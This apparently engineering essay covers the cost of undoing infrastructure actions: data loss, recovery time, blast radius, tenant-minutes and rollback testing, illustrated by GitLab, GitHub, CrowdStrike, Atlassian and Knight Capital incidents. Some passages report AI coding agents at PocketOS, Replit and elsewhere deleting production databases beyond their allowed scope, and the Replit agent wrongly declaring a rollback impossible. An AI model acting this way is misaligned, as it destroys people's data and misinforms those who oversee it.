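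GitLab kept its data loss to six hours because of a snapshot that no recovery plan included. A company that compared this loss only with its daily backup interval might have recorded a success. Nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing the backups, and the failed exports could have continued for much longer.

### Fast return or small loss

The two objectives often conflict. Half an hour after the wrong promotion, the order service's engineers could switch back at once and discard 90,000 writes. They could resynchronise first, which took most of an hour in the slowest drill, and keep nearly all the writes. They could also stay on the promoted copy, build a new replica behind it and recover the 400 missing writes without rushing. This last option avoids another switch, but works only if the promoted copy can carry the load for as long as necessary.

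GitHub could not stay on the West Coast for long because its applications were still on the East Coast, and too many of their database calls had to cross the country. Returning to the East Coast immediately would have discarded more than 30 minutes of users' work. GitHub therefore accepted a badly degraded service while it rebuilt, and wrote that its strategy was to "prioritize data integrity over site usability and time to recovery".

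The stranded writes on the East Coast were few by comparison, with 954 in one of the busiest databases. GitHub saved the logs that contained them and began working out which writes it could merge automatically and which would require contacting users. It reported that it had ultimately lost no user data, though some reconciliation was still going on when it published its account.

GitHub also lost data because the recovery was slow. It had paused its webhooks, and more than five million events queued up. When it started sending them again, the system dropped about 200,000 that had passed an internal expiry time. Engineers then paused delivery, extended the limit and resumed. A long recovery can outlast time limits elsewhere in the system, so a drill should include checks for queues with expiry times as well as for missing database rows.

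GitHub's choice suits a company that looks after other people's work. If a database held only page-view counts, losing half an hour of them would probably be better than a day of poor service. Either way, the company should decide which matters more before an incident. An engineer in the order service who knows only the 15-minute RTO has a strong reason to switch back as soon as they have access, at minute 13. Switching then would discard 39,000 writes, and recovery would still take at least 35 minutes, including warming up and verification. It would miss the RTO and also a five-minute RPO, if the company had one.

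For the same reason, the two numbers in the undo-cost record have to come from the same procedure. The company could truthfully report an undo that keeps the orders and another that is much faster, but it would be wrong to combine the time from one with the data loss from the other.

### When people were wrong about the undo

Engineers at GitHub and GitLab worked out for themselves what data they could recover, but in two well-known cases involving AI coding agents, someone declared the data unrecoverable and later recovered it.

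PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, a programming tool, was working in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The volume held the production database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in a public post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, that the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups on the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

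PocketOS restored that copy, and the rental firms spent Saturday meeting customers whose bookings were missing. Crane helped the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the customer was back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. The widely reported loss of three months of bookings was therefore temporary. But none of these accounts gives a count of recovered records or explains what happened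 to bookings that firms had entered in the old copy over the weekend, which PocketOS would have had to merge with the recovered data.

Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the restoration took 30 minutes, counting from when the two of them got in touch. Counting from the deletion, the recovery took more than 30 hours and probably about two days. Nearly all of that time went on deciding and gaining access, in the terms of the order service's table, because the person who could start the restore worked for another company.

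Railway let customers recover a volume for 48 hours if they deleted it through its website, but it deleted the volume immediately if the request came through its API, the interface that programs and agents use. Abdelwahab wrote that there was "no way to undo it". But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and it has said that the deletion only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

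Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer made the same API call on the wrong volume and asked for help on Railway's forum. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told antjanlaban (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Nothing in the thread indicates that anyone checked the disaster backups. Crane got his data back after a very public complaint and with the chief executive's help, and a company would be unwise to record that as its normal rollback path.

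After the PocketOS case, some customers seem to have expected too much of Railway's ability to recover data. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the user docrocket-mad asked for the same kind of recovery after losing a production database to a delete command run inside it. The reply marked as the solution explains that Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume but not commands that a customer runs inside a working database. Dropping a column in the order service is such a command, so the company could not count on its host's disaster backups to reverse it.

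Railway has since changed its API so that deletions made through it also wait 48 hours. Within a week, the undo window for the same command went from zero to two days. Each entry in an undo-cost record should therefore include the date and the interface as well as the action.

The report that Replit's agent wrongly called a rollback impossible in July 2025 is well supported. The agent had deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies from a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his posts from the time, including one where he wrote that "the rollback did work". Replit's chief executive replied that the company had a one-click restore and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. The Stack (2025) found that Replit's introductory documentation already said a rollback covers database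 changes.

The accounts disagree about who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin did it manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both could be true if Lemkin used Replit's rollback feature. The Stack also doubts that a nine-day-old experiment should be called a production database. None of them reports how long the recovery took or whether any data was lost. The possible loss matters because a rollback on Replit discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint. An undo-cost record for this case can show that an undo existed, but it has to leave the recovery time and data loss blank.

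Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's statement. A user who challenged it today might get a different result. Replit's documentation now describes checkpoint rollback for development databases and separate backups for production ones. Restoring a production backup doesn't delete the newer data, but the customer needs Replit's support staff to recover it. Someone who restores the wrong backup therefore has a second recovery to do, which may well take longer than the first.

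Other owners have recovered less. Antipov (2026) reported in July, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer's backups restored only part of the data.

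## Count the tenants and hosts an action and its undo reach

A 90-minute undo is a much bigger problem for 2,000 shops than for 400, so the undo-cost record also has a column for the blast radius, the number of tenants and hosts reached. Engineers often use "blast radius" for three different counts. The targets are what a command names. The dependants are the hosts and tenants that rely on the targets. The repairs are everything a person or program has to touch to reverse the command.

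Suppose the agent in the invented order service changes a time limit that every host reads. The target is one setting, and the dependants are all 1,200 hosts and 2,000 tenants. If the hosts keep running and check for new settings, an engineer can undo the change by editing that one setting again. If the new value makes the hosts crash at startup, the corrected setting never reaches them, and the engineer has to repair each of the 1,200 hosts individually.

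The company lists all three counts for each action its agent can take.

| Remediation action | Targets | Dependants | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert a configuration value | 1 setting | 1,200 hosts and 2,000 tenants | 1 setting, or up to 1,200 hosts if they crash |
| Drain one cell | 1 cell | 60 hosts and 100 tenants, plus the tenants of any cell that takes over the traffic | The routing rule and 60 hosts that have to warm up again |
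| Promote the shared database replica | 1 database copy | 4 cells with 240 hosts and 400 tenants | Both database copies, the connections from 240 hosts, and every missing or duplicate order |
| Drop a database column | 1 column | Every program that reads the column and every tenant who uses one | A restored copy of the database, the live table and any program that crashed |

An approval request that only repeats the command tells the reviewer the number of targets, which is the smallest count for all four actions.

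### How to get the counts

An inventory query searches the company's list of hosts and tenants and counts an action's targets within seconds. The count is only as accurate as the list, and it doesn't show whether the operator chose the right targets. A dry run, in which a tool reports what it would change without changing it, can reveal a wrong target if someone reads the output. It won't show that a valid setting will crash the hosts that load it.

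To count dependants, engineers need a map of which services rely on which. They usually build it from tracing, which records the path of each request through the system. *Retrofitting Service Dependency Discovery in Distributed Systems* (2025) points out that services without tracing code, such as old or third-party software, leave gaps in the map. The paper also cites throughput losses of 38 to 44 per cent from full tracing, which is a good reason not to trace everything. Gaps in tracing are common enough that *TORAI* (2026) presents a way to find the cause of a fault without complete traces.

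Another approach is to watch network connections from the operating system's kernel, which requires no changes to the services. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) found 32 connections among 20 services this way in three minutes. The researchers wrote the test system themselves and sent it steady traffic, and they say they have no evidence about code that rarely runs. Because undo code rarely runs, a map of the order service made on a normal day might leave out the payment company that staff need for refunds after a wrong promotion.

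Shared storage is also easy to miss. The four cells on the shared database never call one another, so they would look independent on a map that shows only calls between services.

In a drill, staff can observe the counts instead of predicting them. They run the action and its undo, then list the tenants and hosts whose service changed and everything they had to repair. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, automate part of this on a test system with 41 services. They mark every service whose response time, error rate or use of capacity becomes abnormal within 60 seconds of a repair action, and train a model on these marks to predict how far the effects of other actions will spread. The 60-second limit excludes slow effects, such as a queue that takes an hour to fill. Dai and colleagues also warn that the model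 may need updating where the connections between services change within minutes.

### One faulty file and millions of machines

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to its software on customers' Windows machines. The software expected 20 input fields and the update provided 21, which made Windows crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Machines that connected later were unaffected. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that the update hit about 8.5 million devices.

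CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but the withdrawal did not repair machines that had already crashed. Many crashed again before they could download the corrected version. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart each machine, preferably on a wired network, which would connect sooner, and to repair it by hand if it crashed again. A machine with an encrypted disk might also need a recovery key. For a virtual machine in the cloud, an administrator could attach its disk to a working server, delete the faulty file and move the disk back. Restoring a snapshot from before 04:09 was simpler, but it would discard whatever the machine had saved since.

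Customers also had to find out which machines needed repair, and CrowdStrike published queries and dashboards to help them. It introduced automated repair methods on 22 July, three days after the crash. More than 97 per cent of its Windows sensors, the programs installed on customers' machines, were online on 24 July, and about 99 per cent on 29 July. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week.

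These percentages cover all Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed, so they probably overstate the repair's progress. If a tenth of the sensors were on crashed machines, 97 per cent online could mean that 30 per cent of the crashed machines were still down.

### Repair time depends on parallel work

If a bad setting crashes all 1,200 hosts in the order service and each takes 15 minutes to repair by hand, 20 people need

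1,200 × 15 / 20 = 900 minutes,

or 15 hours without a break. That is 300 hours of labour. An automated repair that handles 200 hosts at a time, at 4 minutes per batch, needs six batches and 24 minutes.

The 24-minute figure applies only if the automated repair already exists and can reach a crashed host. Even if engineers needed 14 hours to write and test it, they would finish the repairs sooner than a team working only by hand. The sensible plan is to start repairing by hand while a few people write the automation.

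Larger batches would be faster still, up to a point. Repairing 400 hosts at once would take 12 minutes if each batch still took 4 minutes. But a larger batch can overload a server that all the hosts download their software from or a database they all reconnect to, as happened at Google in June 2025. Parallel work also doesn't shorten the steps that happen once, such as deciding to reverse the change or getting permission.

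### Hundreds of sites to rebuild

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, had far fewer things to repair than CrowdStrike's customers, but each repair was more complicated. On 5 April 2022, its engineers set out to delete an old app from customers' sites. According to the company's review (Atlassian, 2022), the team that requested the deletion supplied identifiers for whole sites instead of for the app, and the deletion interface accepted both kinds without a warning. In 23 minutes, a script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

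Three checks had missed the mistake. Peer reviewers looked at how the script worked but not at which identifiers it contained. A run in the test environment could not have caught the error because the identifiers did not exist there. A first run on 30 live sites succeeded because its identifiers dated from before the misunderstanding. A dry run that printed "site" or "app" beside each identifier would probably have exposed the problem. Monitoring raised no alarm because deleting a site was a normal operation, and the first report came from a customer.

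Atlassian had working backups and could restore any single data store to an earlier point, recover a small number of customers who had deleted their own data, or move everyone to a new environment. But it had not automated restoring hundreds of customers to databases that other customers were still using, so staff had to extract each customer's data from the backups and put it back without disturbing anyone else's.

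The first method took about 70 steps, mostly one after another. Engineers created a new site with new identifiers for each lost one, then had to replace the old identifiers wherever they appeared in other systems and coordinate with the makers of third-party apps. Each batch took about 48 hours, and the whole job would have taken three weeks. On 9 April, engineers proposed reusing the old identifiers instead. The new method had a little over 30 steps, many of which could run in parallel, and restored a site in about 12 hours. It added work at first, because teams had to test it and rewrite their automation while continuing with the old method.

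More than 450 support engineers helped check the restored sites. The last customers got their sites back on 18 April, up to 14 days after losing them. Atlassian missed its RTO but met its one-hour RPO, and it reports that no customer lost more than five minutes of data. For 57 customers, some databases were first restored to an older state, and staff had to recover the missing data afterwards. Later that year, Atlassian reported that it had reduced the number of services that could carry out deletions and was preparing a delay before a site deletion takes effect.

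The first method restored 112 sites and the second restored 771, but those 112 sites had 53 per cent of the affected users. On average, they had almost eight times as many users as the others. When the first method had finished, a progress report that counted sites would have shown 13 per cent restored, although more than half of the users had their service back.

### Tenant-minutes

Tenant-minutes combine the number of tenants with the length of the disruption. If the wrong promotion leaves 400 tenants without normal service for 90 minutes, the total is

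400 × 90 = 36,000 tenant-minutes.

A fault that affects all 2,000 tenants for 18 minutes also comes to 36,000 tenant-minutes, but its effect on the shops is very different. Every shop has a brief gap, and many shoppers will try again later. The 90-minute fault leaves 1,600 shops unaffected, but the other 400 could lose most of a lunchtime's sales. The 18-minute fault exceeds the company's 15-minute RTO by 3 minutes, compared with 75 minutes for the longer one, but it would also bring complaints from up to five times as many shops at once.

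The total depends on what counts as normal service. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) asks whether it is better for all customers to have 5 per cent of their requests fail or for 5 per cent of customers to have every request fail. If the company treats any failures as abnormal service, 90 minutes of the first case in the order service comes to 180,000 tenant-minutes. If it multiplies each tenant's minutes by their failure rate, both cases come to 9,000. The company needs to choose a rule before it compares incidents.

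The order of repairs also affects the total tenant-minutes. If 20 people repair the 1,200 crashed hosts one cell at a time, the first cell is back after 45 minutes, the next after 90 and the last after 15 hours, for a total of 945,000 tenant-minutes. If they repair hosts in random order and no cell works properly until nearly the end, the total approaches 1.8 million with the same labour.

Google uses a similar measure for its office software. Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Meaningful Availability*, define user-uptime as

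user-uptime = total uptime of all users / total uptime and downtime of all users.

A user counts as having service after a successful request, and as lacking it after a failed one, until the next request. Long gaps count as neither, and the cut-off for Gmail is 30 minutes. The more common measure, the share of requests that succeed, gives heavy users more weight. In one group that Hauer and colleagues examined, 1 per cent of users generated 62 per cent of the activity. Programs that keep retrying can also make an outage look worse than it was for most people.

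Weighting tenants equally can be wrong when they differ in size. If one shop places half the orders in a cell of 100 tenants, its outage counts as only one tenant in 100, though it may cost as much as an outage for the other 99 combined. Recording both tenant-minutes and the number of orders the service would normally have handled in that time avoids the need to choose one weighting.

User-uptime would also exclude most of the problems after a wrong promotion. Shoppers' requests succeed on the promoted copy, so those minutes count as uptime even if some earlier orders are missing. The 36,000 figure uses the stricter completion test.

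Hauer and colleagues distinguish long outages from brief ones by finding the worst period of each length, such as the worst minute, hour and day. Google Drive and Hangouts had the same monthly availability on the paper's rescaled chart, but much of Hangouts' lost availability came from one episode of about four hours, while Drive had many short interruptions.

The same method distinguishes the order service's two incidents. Over a 30-day month with all tenants active, both leave availability at about 99.96 per cent. In the worst 18 minutes, availability is 80 per cent for the promotion and zero for the fault that affects everyone. In the worst 90 minutes, it is 80 per cent for both. The method makes the fault that affects everyone look worse and doesn't show that the promotion left 400 shops without normal service for five times as long. The company should therefore also record the longest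 disruption for any one tenant.

### Cells and shuffle sharding limit the spread

A fault that stays in one of the order service's 20 cells affects 100 tenants, or 5 per cent. It also limits repairs to that cell's 60 hosts, which twenty people can repair by hand in 45 minutes. The same people would need 15 hours to repair all 1,200 hosts. AWS likewise expects cells to recover faster because engineers have fewer hosts to examine and change.

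Cells limit the damage from a mistake only if they are separate. AWS recommends that cells share no databases and warns that dependencies between them can quickly cancel the benefit. In the order service, a mistake in the shared database can affect 400 tenants. The router that sends each request to its cell is shared by design, so AWS advises keeping it as simple as possible. Cells also don't limit a command that changes all 20 of them at once. The agent would have to change one cell, watch for signs of trouble and continue only if there were none. CrowdStrike adopted a similar approach for its configuration files after the July 2024 crash.

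Smaller cells lower the limit further but take more work to run. With 40 cells of 50 tenants, a mistake in one cell would reach half as many shops, but staff would have twice as many copies of the service to run. Each cell also has to be large enough for the biggest tenant. Otherwise, that tenant needs its own cell or has to be split across several.

Shuffle sharding limits the spread by giving each customer a different combination of servers. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* uses an example with eight servers, which it calls workers. If AWS divides them into four fixed pairs, a customer whose requests crash both servers in a pair takes down a quarter of all customers. If each customer instead gets any two of the eight, the number of possible pairs is

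(8 × 7) / 2 = 28.

Only customers assigned the same pair of servers lose both, so if customers are spread evenly, the share that loses all service falls from 1/4 to 1/28.

Of the other 27 pairs, 12 include one of the crashed servers and 15 include neither, so about 43 per cent of customers lose one of their two servers. Those customers can continue only if their software retries on the other server and that server can handle the extra load. Route 53, AWS's service for internet addresses, assigns each customer's domain four of 2,048 virtual servers. This allows about 730 billion combinations, enough for AWS to ensure that no two domains share more than two servers.

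Shuffle sharding is most useful when one customer's requests cause the problem. It gives no protection if an agent applies a bad setting to all eight servers. If an agent wrongly restarts a single server, a quarter of customers temporarily lose one of their two servers, the same share as with fixed pairs. AWS notes that the method is harder to use for components that store data, so it would not solve the order service's shared-database problem.

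### Separate limits or one score

A company can use these counts to stop an agent before it acts. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes AI agents that repair routers, switches and other network equipment at a major cloud provider. Before a repair, the system works out which services and customers a failed repair would affect. It also checks that the network has enough spare equipment to do without the device, and that other work in progress won't make the effects worse. If the blast radius is above a set limit, the system blocks the action and refers it to a human.

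The check for other work matters because two actions can each be within the limit and still do too much damage together. If two agents each drained one cell of the order service, they would affect 200 tenants in total, and the remaining cells might not have room for the traffic.

Malik reports that no autonomous action exceeded its predicted blast radius. But the paper gives neither the limits nor the number of actions, and a system that always predicted a very large blast radius would get the same result. The three checks also concern what a failed action would affect, and none counts the repairs that undoing it would require.

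Some designers prefer to combine everything into one score, so that an agent choosing between draining a cell and promoting a replica can rank them consistently. A score also means the on-call engineer doesn't have to weigh tenants against minutes. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* calculates blast radius itself as one number, weighting each dependent service by its traffic and its chance of trouble.

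Dai and colleagues argue for keeping blast radius, reversibility and uncertainty separate. In their example, restarting a database and clearing a cache are both 70 per cent likely to succeed, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, compared with 0.10 and 0.98 for clearing the cache. This shows that the chance of success is a poor score, but it doesn't show that the three measures must be kept separate, because a single score that included blast radius would also distinguish the two actions. If the cache protects a heavily loaded database, as in Huang and colleagues' example, a blast radius of 0.10 is also far too low.

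The experiment by Dai and colleagues is better evidence. When they combined the three measures into one, the share of repairs that failed or made matters worse rose from 11.2 to 15.2 per cent. Part of that rise is probably because the combined version passed only 15 per cent of decisions to humans, compared with 36.5 per cent for the full system. When they adjusted several methods to ask humans about equally often, the share was 13.8 per cent for the best method with a single safety cost and 11.4 per cent for the full system. This smaller advantage was measured on one test system with simulated operators.

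Even their system uses a single score, but only after rejecting every action that exceeds a limit on any of the three measures. In one test, the highest-ranked repair for a payment service was a restart that could have corrupted transactions in progress. The restart exceeded the reversibility limit, so the system drained connections instead, and the fault cleared in 52 seconds. The order service could work the same way, by first ruling out actions that reach too many tenants or need too many repairs and then ranking the rest by expected tenant-minutes.

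## Test rollback before release, and why this is often skipped

Limits on an agent's blast radius depend on the undo working. After a faulty software release, the usual undo is a rollback, which returns the servers to the previous release. Most deployment tools offer this as a single command. But the command changes only the program, so the old program has to work with whatever data the new one has written.

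Suppose a new release of the invented order service has a bug that saves some prices in a shared cache as text, such as "12.50 euros", instead of numbers. Product pages crash when they read those prices. An engineer rolls back within two minutes, but the pages keep crashing because the old release reads the same cache entries and can't calculate with text either.

The database still holds the correct prices, so clearing the cache would fix the pages. But clearing all of it at once could overload the database, as in the example from Huang and colleagues. Deleting only the bad entries would be safer, as would releasing a small patch that treats an unreadable price as missing and fetches it from the database again.

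### Why teams test the way back less

If a team releases every working day and rolls back twice a year, its ordinary work tests the release process more than a hundred times as often as the rollback process.

Rollback is also harder to prepare for than an upgrade. Programmers writing a new release can add code to read the old data formats, but those who wrote the old release couldn't prepare for formats that didn't exist yet. The tests that the old release passed months ago used only data from that release or earlier ones.

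The number of combinations also grows quickly. With 12 versions in circulation, there are 12 × 11 = 132 ways to move from one version to another, and 66 of them are rollbacks. A company may not need to test them all. In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that moving between consecutive major or minor versions was enough to trigger more than 80 per cent of the upgrade failures they studied. Moving between versions two apart triggered another 9 per cent. If rollbacks follow the same pattern, testing the 11 between consecutive versions would find most of the faults.

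Each test is slow, however. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) notes that a distributed storage system can carry out hundreds of thousands of ordinary operations in a second but takes tens of seconds or even minutes to upgrade. A test suite that includes version changes therefore runs far fewer cases in a night.

A rollback that passed its test in March can fail in June even if nobody has changed the rollback script. By then, the company may have deleted the old build to save space, the old release's certificates may have expired, or another service may no longer provide an interface that the old release calls.

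Finally, teams get credit for the features they ship. A rollback test delays the release, and if it passes, the team has nothing to show for the delay. At GitLab, nobody was responsible for testing the backups, and at many companies probably nobody is responsible for testing rollbacks.

### Change formats in two steps

According to AWS, the most common reason a release cannot be rolled back is a protocol change, meaning a change to the format of stored data or the rules by which servers communicate. For example, a new release may start compressing data before writing it to disk. After a rollback, the old release doesn't decompress that data, so it fails to read it.

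The trouble can start before anyone rolls back. Large services replace their servers a few at a time to stay available, so the old and new releases run together for a while. If they share storage, servers on the old release will encounter compressed data.

A protocol change can be as small as one number. In another AWS example, two servers send each other a signal, called a heartbeat, every five seconds to show that they are running. If a heartbeat does not arrive in time, the waiting server closes the connection. A programmer changes the interval to ten seconds. Each release works well on its own, but when they run side by side, the new servers' heartbeats arrive too late for the old servers, which disconnect them. In a large service, this can cause an outage during the release and another during the rollback.

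AWS avoids these problems by splitting such a change into two releases, a technique called two-phase deployment. Its example is a service changing the format of its stored data from XML to JSON.

| Release | Reads | Writes | Why engineers can return to the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | XML | XML | |
| Prepare | XML and JSON | XML | Nobody has written any JSON yet |
| Activate | XML and JSON | JSON | The Prepare release can read JSON |

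Engineers can reverse either step alone, but not both. Once the first server on the Activate release writes JSON to storage, the original release cannot read that data, even if engineers roll back to the Prepare release first. They would have to convert all the JSON back to XML before undoing the Prepare step, so AWS usually waits a few days before activating, in case it needs to return to the original release.

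The heartbeat change works the same way. In the Prepare release, every server accepts a gap of ten seconds between signals but still sends one every five. In the Activate release, the servers start sending one every ten. Because heartbeats leave no stored data, engineers could reverse both releases, as long as every server has rolled back Activate before any server starts rolling back Prepare.

Two-phase deployment fails if even one server misses the Prepare release, because that server cannot read what the others write after activation. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, so a success report does not confirm that every server has the release. The AWS engineer who describes the method once coordinated a protocol change across many DynamoDB services and checked at the end of each phase that every server had the new release.

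The method takes two releases and several days, and the code for reading XML has to stay until somebody has rewritten every old record. For smaller changes, AWS prefers formats in which a server keeps any fields it doesn't recognise. A new release can then add a field without a second phase, because old servers won't erase it when they update the same record.

### Run the test in both directions

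AWS runs a three-stage upgrade-downgrade test under realistic simulated traffic to find unsafe changes, rather than relying on people to spot them by reading the code.

1. Engineers install the new release on about half of the servers, so that both releases run together.
2. They install it on the rest.
3. They roll back in the same gradual way until every server runs the old release.

Each stage has to last long enough for every interface, background process and scheduled job to run at least once. If the order service bills its tenants in a nightly job, a full test takes about three days. A company that releases daily would have to start the job by hand in each stage, or run the full test only for releases that change a format or protocol.

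Faults went unnoticed in two of AWS's own test environments and later appeared in production. In one, each service had a single server, so the old and new releases never ran together. The other had several servers per service, but engineers updated them all at once to save time. AWS now uses several servers per service and the same deployment settings in testing as in production. A rollback may also have to update servers in a different order from the release. When a data format changes, a release usually starts with the servers that read the data, and a rollback with the servers that write it.

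### Is rollback really the least tested path?

Engineers often say recovery code is the least tested code in a system, and Brown and Patterson made a similar complaint in 2001. The research usually cited to support this claim is only about related subjects.

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined 198 randomly selected user-reported failures in five systems for storing and processing data. Forty-eight were catastrophic, affecting all or most users. In 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the fault in 58 per cent of them. Some error handlers were empty or contained only a note to finish them later.

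So developers did neglect code that rarely runs in these systems, at least in the cases that ended badly. But Yuan and colleagues studied error handling, not rollback. The 92 per cent figure is also partly a result of how such systems are built, because a system designed to survive individual errors will seldom go down completely unless its error handling fails.

Zhang and colleagues collected 123 failures from eight systems, all of a kind that occurs only during an upgrade. These failures affected all or most users in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent in the earlier study. Users or operators found 63 per cent of them only after the new version was released. About two thirds arose because two versions handled stored data or messages in incompatible ways. Three servers were enough to reproduce any of the 123 failures, and almost 90 per cent needed no special timing, so it would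 have been easy to find many of them in a test.

Zhang and colleagues built a testing tool that found 20 new upgrade failures in four systems, but they did not measure rollback either. The tool's three scenarios all go forward. The tool stops a whole cluster and upgrades it, upgrades the servers one at a time, or adds new servers to an old cluster.

One of the 20 failures still prevented rollback. When operators upgraded Cassandra, a widely used database, from version 3.11.4 to 4.0, the new version would not start if it found tables in a certain older form. Before stopping, it wrote a log in its new format. If the operator then returned to 3.11.4, the old version crashed when it read that log, so neither version would run.

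The sample gives little idea of how often rollback fails. Zhang and colleagues note that users may not report a failure they solved by downgrading, so successful downgrades are probably underrepresented. The researchers also searched for reports containing the word "upgrade", so they could have missed failures that users described only as a bad rollback.

Later work has improved upgrade tests. Han and colleagues, whose tool also tests upgrades, found 15 previously unknown data-format bugs in the latest stable versions of three storage systems. Six of the bugs crashed the cluster and four lost or corrupted data. They also explain an older Cassandra bug in which a query for one row returned two after an upgrade, but only if somebody had dropped the table's last column and the row ended at the boundary of a storage block. A rollback test on a few tidy sample records would be unlikely to include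 that combination.

Some research from 2026 covers rollback directly, but for AI agents rather than infrastructure. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to the AI components of embodied agents, such as robots, and injected problems like sensor noise after each upgrade. Rollback succeeded in 79.6 per cent of attempts, with 48 attempts in each run, and the agents' performance recovered only partly. The failure rate of about one in five is a useful warning, but it doesn't transfer to a database or a web service. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on AI agents that keep memory over time and found that 27 offered any rollback mechanism. Those 27 include easy cases such as reverting a stored fact, and mechanisms for undoing a payment or a deletion are rarer.

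The "least tested" claim is therefore plausible but unproven, because none of these studies compares how much testing rollback code gets with how much other code gets. The evidence better supports the claim that upgrades reach users with serious faults that simple tests could have found. Even two research teams that set out to fix this problem tested only upgrades, not rollbacks.

### A rollback that spread the fault

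On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software release went wrong and a rollback made the problem worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated and described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges through eight servers. The servers still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new release was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched the old function on. Starting on 27 July, a technician installed the new code on seven of the servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

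When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. That function used to count the shares it bought or sold and stop when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counting to another part of the program and had not retested Power Peg, so it now sent orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about four million trades.

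While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This restored the old program, including Power Peg, on those servers. Customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set for the new code, but the old program used the same flag to start Power Peg, so the fault spread. The SEC does not say how much of the loss came after this step.

An upgrade-downgrade test with flagged orders would probably have exposed the problem in its first stage, when half of the servers still had the old code. The SEC recommended simpler measures. A second person checking the installation could have found the missed server, and staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped the orders even if no one knew which version was at fault.

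From about 8 a.m., Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying most of the findings.

A disaster recovery test at Knight had also gone wrong. In October 2011, one of the firm's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million when trading began on Monday. Any rollback test has to include removing the test data afterwards.

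### Kubernetes gets a way back

Kubernetes is a widely used program for running software on groups of machines, called clusters. Its control plane assigns software to machines and stores the cluster's state in a database. Kubernetes releases about three minor versions a year, and for most of its history it had no supported way to return the control plane to an earlier version. InfoQ's *Amazon EKS Adds Kubernetes Version Rollback Within 7 Days of an Upgrade* reports that some companies responded by putting off upgrades and going without security patches. Others built a second cluster beside the first, which doubled their infrastructure costs during the upgrade.

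Kubernetes' *KEP-4330* (2023), a design proposal, applies the idea behind two-phase deployment to the whole control plane. An administrator installs the new program but sets it to emulate the previous version. If version 1.31 emulates 1.30, features new in 1.31 stay off, and features that 1.31 removed are still available. The program also writes each type of record in the newest format that every version in a set range can read, so the old program can take over again. If all goes well, the administrator raises the emulated version, and the new features and formats come into use.

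Separating the steps also makes faults easier to find. If something breaks while the new program is still emulating the old version, the program itself is the likely cause, because no features have changed. The emulation doesn't reproduce the old version's bugs, so it can't guarantee identical behaviour, and it excludes experimental features.

Kubernetes (2024) dates the emulation option to version 1.32, although an early form appeared in 1.31. The option creates extra work for the project's programmers, who must keep the behaviour of up to three earlier minor versions in the code, according to a Kubernetes notice to contributors.

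Google helped develop this feature and added it to GKE, its managed Kubernetes service. Fan and Zhou's *Introducing two-step control plane minor upgrades with rollback safety* describes an upgrade that pauses while the new program emulates the old version. Amazon added rollback to its service, EKS, in 2026, and AWS's *Roll back a cluster to a previous Kubernetes version* gives the rules. Both services can roll back one minor version, but their undo windows come at different points.

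| | Google GKE | Amazon EKS |
|---|---|---|
| State of the cluster during the undo window | New program, old features | New program, new features |
| Length of the window | 6 hours to 7 days, as the customer chooses | 7 days after the upgrade finishes |
| What closes it early | The customer completes the upgrade | The customer upgrades again or turns on an EKS feature that the old version doesn't support |

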